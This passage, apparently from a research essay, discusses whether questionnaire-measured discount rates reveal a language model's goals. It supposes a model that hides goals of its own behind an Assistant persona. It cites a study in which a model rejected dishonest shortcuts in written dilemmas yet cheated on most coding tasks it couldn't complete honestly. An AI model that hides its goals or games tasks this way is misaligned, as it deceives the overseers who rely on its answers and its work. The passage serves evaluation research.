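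They leave open whether the Assistant accounts for all of a model's goal-directed behaviour. If it does, the Assistant's time preference is relevant to how the model will act, as long as the model stays in the Assistant persona. If the underlying model has goals of its own and plays the Assistant to serve them, the Assistant's answers to a questionnaire may reveal nothing about those goals.

Either way, behaviour has to be checked separately from stated answers. In the study by Ozer and Nti, GPT-5.6 Sol rejected dishonest shortcuts in all 200 written dilemmas, then cheated in 103 of 120 coding tasks that it couldn't complete honestly. Those dilemmas concerned honesty, but there is no obvious reason to expect answers about patience to predict behaviour any better.

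A questionnaire discount rate would be useful evidence about a model's goals if it stayed the same across wordings and characters when payments were guaranteed, and if it also predicted what the model did when waiting meant giving something up. For example, a test could let an agent accept a lower score on its current task in exchange for extra computing time after the task ends, without telling it to value that time. Repeatedly accepting this trade would be much more direct evidence of long-range goals than preferring $55 in 117 days to $54 today. The discount rate is already relevant to narrower questions, such as how a financial assistant will advise its users, if the researcher measures it with the prompts the assistant will actually receive.
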